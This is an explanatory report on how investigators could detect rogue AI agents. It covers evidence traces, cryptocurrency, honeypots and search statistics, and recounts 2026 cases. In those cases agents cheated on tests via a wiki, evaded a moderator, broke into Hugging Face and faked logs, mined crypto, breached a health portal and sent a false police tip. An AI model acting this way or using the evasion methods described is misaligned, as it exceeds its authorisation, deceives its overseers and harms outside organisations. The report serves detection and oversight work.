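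Each trace has a common lawful explanation, so an investigator would need several that fit together. One suspicious combination would be trading profits that pay for the servers and models running the trading, while no money ever reaches a person. A trading firm also buys servers out of its profits, but it normally pays wages, taxes and owners too. A developer who reinvests all the profits could produce the same pattern.

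The way copies handle money affects how easily an investigator can trace them to a person. Qu and colleagues describe copies that share one wallet that the developer set up, copies that pay the developer a share of their surplus, and copies that keep everything they earn. The first two arrangements leave a trail to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect these two to appear before the third because they are more profitable for the developer.

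Copies also make an agent harder to stop. If cloud companies shut down three copies a day and the agent starts four, the number keeps growing. An investigator who finds one copy should therefore look for others before shutting it down, perhaps by checking which accounts react the same way to the same news.

The evidence is scattered across different companies. A broker can see that a customer withdrew $500 but not that the money paid for a server, and the cloud company providing the server doesn't know about the trades. According to Bollinger and colleagues, no institution currently combines these kinds of information to look for AI systems outside human control.

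### Twelve traces, ranked by experts

Bollinger and colleagues studied how much an outsider could find with open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security and digital investigation, and listed 12 traces. They rated the detection value of five traces as high and only one as low.

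| Trace | How feasible it is to monitor | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' published transcripts of an AI disobeying or manipulating them | High | High |
| Doing far more than a task requires, or using great skill for a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an AI is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other servers | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
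| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low |

The other six, all of medium value, include public code, databases of AI incidents, and recurring patterns in how agents set up servers.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 published transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour. This method depends on users noticing a problem and posting about it. It works for agents that stray from a user's instructions, but a self-sovereign agent has no user to post its transcripts, and traders may not want to publish theirs.

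Excessive thoroughness was one of the signs the experts on behaviour trusted most. One explained that a human attacker might disguise a single function in a program, while an AI might disguise the whole program because it doesn't get tired or bored. In trading, a customer might ask an agent to compare the price of Ford shares at two brokers and find that it has opened accounts at six. But an exchange that sees only the orders doesn't know the task, so it can't judge whether the agent did too much.

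One way to search for an agent is to monitor the traffic to model providers, because the most capable models need expensive hardware. A cybersecurity director said that running one takes at least eight to sixteen specialised processors, so most agents have to send their requests to a few large companies. The director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But ordinary developers send so many similar requests that only an unusual volume or timing would stand out.

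An agent can also avoid model providers by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If the model runs on the operator's own computer, an outside observer sees almost nothing. One interviewee dismissed models that run on computers costing less than $5,000 as too weak to worry about, but an agent could rent a larger machine. An investigator would then have to find the server rental instead of calls to a model provider.

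Non-human pace got a low value because it is easy to disguise. The experts knew of an agent that had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do. But attackers have long added random delays to their programs, and an agent could work only during office hours. One expert added that an agent with plenty of time might split its work into ordinary steps and so have human-like timing without trying to hide. In a market, pace is an even weaker clue, since thousands of authorised bots also trade all night.

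These rankings are expert judgements. Bollinger and colleagues measured no error rates and, in June 2026, knew of no confirmed case to test the traces on. Their findings on infrastructure come from four interviews, and their findings on behaviour come from three. The experts also disagreed. One thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended investigating agents as one would human suspects. Another, who had spent years trying to flag unusual computer activity automatically, said "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known attacks had worked better, but few rogue agents are known that could be described in this way.

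### What cryptocurrency changes

An agent renting a server for $200 a month could pay from a bank account, but the account must be in somebody's name and the bank can block the payment. If it pays in cryptocurrency instead, it needs only a pair of cryptographic keys, which it can create itself, and a cloud company that accepts the currency. Qu and colleagues report that some sellers of computing and AI models already accept cryptocurrency.

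*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that such access creates new ways for AI to cause harm. An agent can hold and move money without a bank, nobody can reverse a completed payment, and an address doesn't reveal whether its owner is a person or an AI. An agent can also mix its money with other people's to hide where it came from. Marino and Juels warn that a rogue agent that raised money just by trading cryptocurrencies might not stand out from other users of the blockchain.

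The agent could also publish a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that pays automatically when someone meets its conditions. A supplier could then sell the agent computing power without trusting it or knowing that it was an AI.

Companies can still intervene in some cryptocurrency transactions. An exchange that converts cryptocurrency to dollars may ask for identification, though an agent could choose an exchange with lax checks or spend the cryptocurrency directly. Issuers of major stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze funds. Marino and Juels acknowledge that issuers can do this, so their statement that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen" is too strong.

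An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet still depends on the machines it runs on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* criticises projects that claim otherwise, because someone can shut down the agent's servers or model. The hosting company can therefore stop the agent even if using cryptocurrency prevents a bank from doing so.

Cryptocurrency makes the search easier in one respect. To follow money from a trading profit to a server payment through banks, an investigator needs records from several companies. On a public blockchain, anyone can follow it if the agent hasn't mixed it with other funds and they know which address belongs to the cloud company.

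Marino and Juels call for researchers to extend existing fraud-detection systems, such as those of the blockchain-tracing company Chainalysis, to detect rogue AI. They also want wallets and exchanges to watch for unauthorised use by agents, and suggest that stablecoin issuers could require evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check, for unusual payments. They admit that an agent might trick a person into approving such a payment.

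The proposal is sensible but untested. Tracing works best from a known starting point, such as a wallet that received stolen money. A rogue agent that earns money through lawful trading provides no such starting point unless its former operator reports the wallet it was using. Operators who lose control of an agent should therefore report its addresses quickly, even if this is embarrassing.

### Decoys for rogue agents

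Investigators could also use decoys to attract rogue agents. An online post, *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, proposes decoy services that would be valuable to a rogue agent but almost useless to anyone else, such as cloud computing with minimal identity checks or abandoned servers that still seem to work. Some decoys would be obvious and others well hidden, so which ones an agent found would give some idea of its ability. The post recommends setting up the decoys while rogue agents are rare, to learn how much traffic they normally attract.

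A few decoys would catch few agents. Suppose 1,000 companies rent out servers without asking for identification, 10 of them are decoys, and an agent rents from five at random. The agent has about a 5 per cent chance of choosing at least one decoy. If 100 of the companies are decoys, the chance rises to 41 per cent.

The decoys would also attract people, because criminals, dissidents and others who value their privacy want anonymous servers. The operator of a decoy would therefore need a second test to tell whether a visitor was an AI. This could be a compulsory field for the name of the model the visitor uses, which worked well in the earlier experiments on attacking agents. Even a visitor that was certainly an AI might have permission, because the person running it could have told it to find the cheapest server available.

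The most obvious objection is that capable agents would recognise and avoid the decoys. The post accepts that a superintelligent AI probably would, but argues that less capable rogue agents are also dangerous and that checking for traps would slow them down. The problem may come sooner than this suggests, because agents far from superintelligent recognised planted messages in the earlier experiments and often concluded that the server was a trap.

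Commenters on the post also objected that AI developers train models on internet text, so a published description of a decoy, or even the post itself, could teach a future agent what to avoid. The post's author replied that a decoy's operator could publish how often agents had found it without revealing where it was or how it worked. That would protect individual decoys but not the general idea, which is already public. An agent that responded by avoiding all anonymous servers would at least have to deal with companies that check identities, which might make it easier to find.

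The post reports no trials. If a network of decoys attracted no agents, that could mean that there were none, that they had recognised the traps, or that they did not need what the decoys offered.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

Suppose a broker picks 10,000 accounts at random, searches them for rogue agents, investigates every flag and finds none. Let *p* be the share of all accounts that rogue agents control, and *s* the sensitivity of the search. Each account then has a probability *sp* of leading to a discovery, and the chance of finding nothing in *N* accounts is

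(1 − *sp*)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*sNp*).

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *sNp* is about 3. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of rogue accounts is therefore

*p* = 3 / (*sN*).

If the search catches half of the rogue agents it examines, the limit is 3/(0.5 × 10,000), or 0.06 per cent. Bitquery examined about 2.3 million wallets on Polymarket. In a market with that many accounts, up to 1,380 could still belong to rogue agents. The table shows the limit for other searches of a market of that size.

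| Sensitivity | Rogue accounts not ruled out after searching 10,000 | After searching 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 767 | 77 |
| 50% | 1,380 | 138 |
| 10% | 6,900 | 690 |
| 1% | 69,000 | 6,900 |

Even searching every account wouldn't rule out rogue agents. If there were four rogue accounts, a test with a sensitivity of 50 per cent would have about a 6 per cent chance of missing them all.

The formula assumes that the broker chose the accounts at random from the whole market. If the broker searched only customers who had declared an agent, the limit applies only to those customers. The formula also assumes that the search catches or misses each account independently. If one agent controls 1,000 accounts that all behave alike, a detector that misses one will probably miss the others, and the true limit will be higher. The limit also covers only the number of accounts, not the money in them.

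Sensitivity has to be measured across the whole search, including the investigation. If the detector flags 80 per cent of rogue agents, but investigators believe a false explanation for 40 per cent of those flagged, the search has a sensitivity of 48 per cent.

Above all, the formula assumes that the broker knows the search's sensitivity for agents that hide. The broker could estimate this by building 20 agents, telling them to exceed their instructions without getting caught, and running the search on them. If the search caught 10, the estimate would be 50 per cent, but with so few agents the true figure could plausibly be as low as 30 per cent. Using 30 per cent instead of 50 would raise the limit from 1,380 accounts to 2,300.

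Those 20 agents would also hide only in ways that the broker had thought of, and a real rogue agent might use a method that the search almost never detects. If the search's sensitivity to such agents were 0.03 per cent, the formula would give a limit of 100 per cent, so finding no agents in 10,000 accounts would rule out nothing. A broker that reports an empty search should therefore state the sensitivity it assumed and describe the test agents it used to measure it.

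## How known cases of unauthorised agents came to light

Five cases from 2026 show how people have noticed real agents, rather than purpose-built test agents, acting without permission. All the agents belonged to known developers, who could check their own records to find out what had happened.

| Case | What the agent did | First known signal | Time taken | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
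| Alibaba-affiliated team | Tried to mine cryptocurrency | Security alarms | Noticed during training | The team's own paper, reported in March |
| German wiki | OpenAI agents shared answers to test questions | Unwanted posts | 9 days for a moderator, about 3 months for outside researchers | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems | Unusual network activity | 10 days from the start of the attack | OpenAI's announcement in July |
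| Australian Medicare portal | An OpenAI agent got into a health data portal | | About 3 months until the government knew | An email to the government |
| Philadelphia police site | Claude sent a false tip | Anthropic's investigation of its own tests | About 2 months | Anthropic's report, 9 October |

### A dormant wiki fills with messages

DSEwiki is a 25-year-old German-language website for programmers that any visitor can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in the past decade. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes how a group of OpenAI's agents took it over. OpenAI had apparently given them timed research questions and let them look up answers online, but blocked them from posting anything. They posted on the wiki anyway, and used it to share answers and ways round their restrictions.

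| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first edit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first edit on DSEwiki | 0 |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them | 9 |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week | 23 |
| 21 June | Addresses linked to OpenAI visit for the first time | 28 |
| 22 June | The edits stop, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July | 29 |
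| Late August | Outside researchers find the messages | About 95 |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | 103 |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident | 104 |

The moderator was the first outsider known to have noticed. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) describes the June clean-up as the removal of spam. The moderator could see every message without knowing that a company's test had gone wrong. On 19 June an agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

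Agents were unusually easy to spot on the wiki. It normally received about two edits a year, so almost anything posted there in June was likely to be the agents' work, and a detector could have mistaken very few humans for agents. On a busy website or an exchange, the agents' activity would be mixed with that of many humans.

The events of 21 and 22 June suggest that OpenAI found the messages and stopped the agents. The agents had edited public wikis on 26 of the previous 30 days, so it is unlikely that they stopped by chance the day after the first visit. A test that was about to end anyway could produce the same pattern. But 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki on 26 June, so several people at the company had probably heard about it by then.

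### How outside researchers found the messages

After the attack on Hugging Face, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, went looking for rogue agents with two colleagues. According to the appendix Willison quotes, they asked the Chinese language model Kimi K3 what kinds of website such agents might be able to write on, and its list included early wikis. They used a script to explore each category and asked Kimi for well-known examples. One of the first wiki programs it named was the one DSEwiki appears to use.

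Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, adds that they asked Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for message boards if it went rogue. This is an easy way to generate leads, and it may work because models trained on similar text tend to have similar ideas. It would be less useful against an agent that chose a place no model would suggest.

The search also depended on what the websites had kept. DSEwiki saves the text of every edit longer than 64 characters, even if a moderator later deletes the page, so the researchers could rebuild most of the deleted messages. Other sites keep less, and some pages cannot be recovered. Agents that used a site with no edit history could have left no record.

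### What marked the posts as agents' work

The messages provided different evidence on automation, AI decisions, the operator and authorisation.

Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers noticed the posts came at superhuman speed. The edits averaged 13,000 a week, or more than one a minute, day and night, which was good evidence of automation. A script can post that fast too, but it would not normally notice that a moderator was working through the alphabet and warn others. The posts also concentrated on technical questions of the kind developers use to test AI models, and their writers called themselves and each other agents.

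The agents' operator was harder to identify. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used more than 3,700 names. About half suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose a name like that. About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from addresses on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The visits from OpenAI's network in San Francisco were better evidence, because an impostor could not easily have arranged them. OpenAI's acknowledgement then settled who the operator was.

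The agents were discussing how to cheat and avoid detection, and Von Arx thought it "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted this. But the researchers could read only what the agents had posted. OpenAI holds the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, and the researchers believe it would reveal much more about the agents' motives. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had warned that incident reports based on public data leave out this kind of evidence.

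### Following names and phrases to other sites

The researchers published their data, and within hours others were using it to look for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the data to an AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases the other agents had used. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers soon traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

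Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators had each found more than ten sites by 9 September. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim. Axios reported that most finds were only a handful of posts, that much of the activity lacked independent confirmation, and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

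Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. If the same long, meaningless string of characters appears on two websites in the same week, it is very unlikely that two unconnected people wrote it. Investigators also matched posts by subject, such as cancer rates in Iowa, which is weaker evidence because plenty of people have an ordinary reason to look those up. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites in which agents coordinated their answers to one Iowa cancer task, a far more distinctive pattern than a single question about Iowa.

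Once the names and phrases were public, anyone could copy them, so a matching post from June is much better evidence than one from October, if the website's dates are reliable.

When people search separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much they have all missed. Suppose that 12 (an invented figure) of Yoon's 18 sites were also among the 23 that Von Arx's group found. Yoon would then have found 12/23 of the group's sites, or about half. If Yoon also found about half of all affected sites, there would be about 35 in total (18 × 23 / 12). This estimate would tend to be too low, because the method assumes independent searches, and these all drew on the same wiki data and probably missed many of the same sites.

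A website's owner can search records that volunteers can't see. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own systems and announced on 5 October that it had found activity by agents it believed were OpenAI's. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the agents had made unapproved edits and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May, about five months before the announcement. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that some agents used the tool to write notes about their tasks but did not appear to coordinate there.

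A broker could try something similar by investigating odd order labels that recur across apparently unrelated accounts. Many programming interfaces let a customer's software attach its own label to each order, but an ordinary order typed into a web form has none.

### OpenAI's account

Before the report came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond properly to findings it had not seen. The spokesperson also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks and kept it quiet. Others said that attempts to investigate more widely had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said the claim about its lawyers was false.

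On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident". It said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning a model's failure to follow its developer's intentions, "largely as a research question" to discuss in scientific publications. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because the attack compromised both companies' systems. The wiki activity had seemed to be another example of behaviour OpenAI had already described. The company added that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases.

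Writing on an old wiki does much less damage than breaking into a company, but this distinction meant that the wiki's owners didn't hear from OpenAI at first. Satter and Seetharaman report that Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEwiki, received an unsigned email from OpenAI only after Reuters had presented the company with further findings. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the incident.

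The European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to send one. Nolan thought the EU's AI Act might require it. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, found that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI had signed did not apply to this kind of event.

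Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. The attack started 17 days after the main wiki activity ended, so an early announcement could have prompted closer checks. But the two groups of agents were probably separate, and OpenAI's own security alarms did not prevent the attack, so a public warning might not have either.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The public learned of those cases at least two and a half months after they happened.

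### Alarms inside the developer

An Alibaba-affiliated team was training an agent called ROME when it tried to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning new coins by running calculations on computers. It also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. It had not been prompted to do either. Its actions set off internal security alarms, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The team tightened the agent's restrictions, changed its training and described the episode in its own paper. Mining and hidden connections are familiar signs of a break-in, so ordinary security software may be fairly good at catching an agent that does either.

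A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity on 27 June, 12 days before the company's agents began attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were taking an internal test of their hacking skills and using an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Staff traced the activity to OpenAI's own evaluations and decided that the run could continue. According to a letter from Representative Casar's office, OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity again on 5 July, and evaluations again continued. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July and, by its own account, disclosed it the next day.

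On 27 June, staff correctly concluded that the traffic came from evaluations. This established who was operating the agents, but not whether the agents had permission to do what they were doing. A broker could make the same mistake by tracing strange orders to a customer's registered agent and closing the case without checking whether the agent was allowed to place them.

Afterwards, OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, its chief scientist and two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at the company. They mostly examined the period from 7 to 13 July, and earlier incidents were outside their scope. METR (2026) explains that they made the last visit because they had pointed out gaps in the transcripts and OpenAI offered a fuller set. Their report, published on 26 August, did not explicitly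 mention the wiki, which another group soon found without access to OpenAI's records. Even investigators with good access can miss incidents if someone else decides which weeks they examine.

### A health portal and a police tip line

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. According to Bot Mutiny, the government found out from an email. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

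In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, which may have kept detectives from wasting time on it but didn't show them that an AI had sent it. Anthropic disclosed such cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

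In both cases, the affected organisation relied on someone else to explain what had happened. A police department receives many worthless tips and has little reason to investigate who sent each one. The developer has a record of what its agent did, but has to check that record to discover the problem.

### Which signals gave the agents away

In two of the five cases, those of Alibaba and Hugging Face, the first known warning was network activity flagged by the developer's own systems. On the German wiki, the first known warning came from content. Outside researchers also relied mainly on content to find the agents, and used network addresses mostly to work out whose they were. Anthropic traced the Philadelphia tip by investigating its own tests. The email about the Medicare portal shows how the government learned of the breach, but not what first exposed the agent.

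None of these accounts describes a case that began with a victim complaining to the developer. The wiki's operator spent hours deleting messages, but someone who thinks an ordinary spammer is responsible has no reason to write to OpenAI.

The agents also don't seem to have tried very hard to look human. Those on the wiki called themselves agents and posted faster than any person could, though some impersonated the site's moderators and some discussed ways to hide where they were connecting from. According to Casar's letter, agents in the Hugging Face case faked records of their actions and tried to alter the logs. In both cases, the agents were trying to avoid interference or conceal particular actions, which is different from passing as an ordinary human user over several weeks.

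The cases are therefore little guide to how long a careful mimic would go unnoticed. An agent that had posted on DSEwiki twice a week, in German and under an ordinary first name, might still be posting there undetected. A market leaves less evidence to examine than a wiki, because it records only traders' orders and a wiki keeps everything its visitors write.

### Has an agent without an operator earned money?

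The most recent expert statements on whether any agents run without an operator are from 2026. Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent in April, and Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in June.

None of the five cases here is a confirmed example. ROME came closest because it tried to mine cryptocurrency, but it was running on its developer's computers, and Axios does not report that it earned anything. The unidentified agents that reportedly tried to trade on Quidax in September may be a more recent example, but their trades failed.

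To confirm such a case, an investigator would have to find a profitable wallet that a program controls and show that no person was giving the program instructions or could collect its profits. A person who wanted to avoid responsibility for the program's trades would have good reason to stay hidden.
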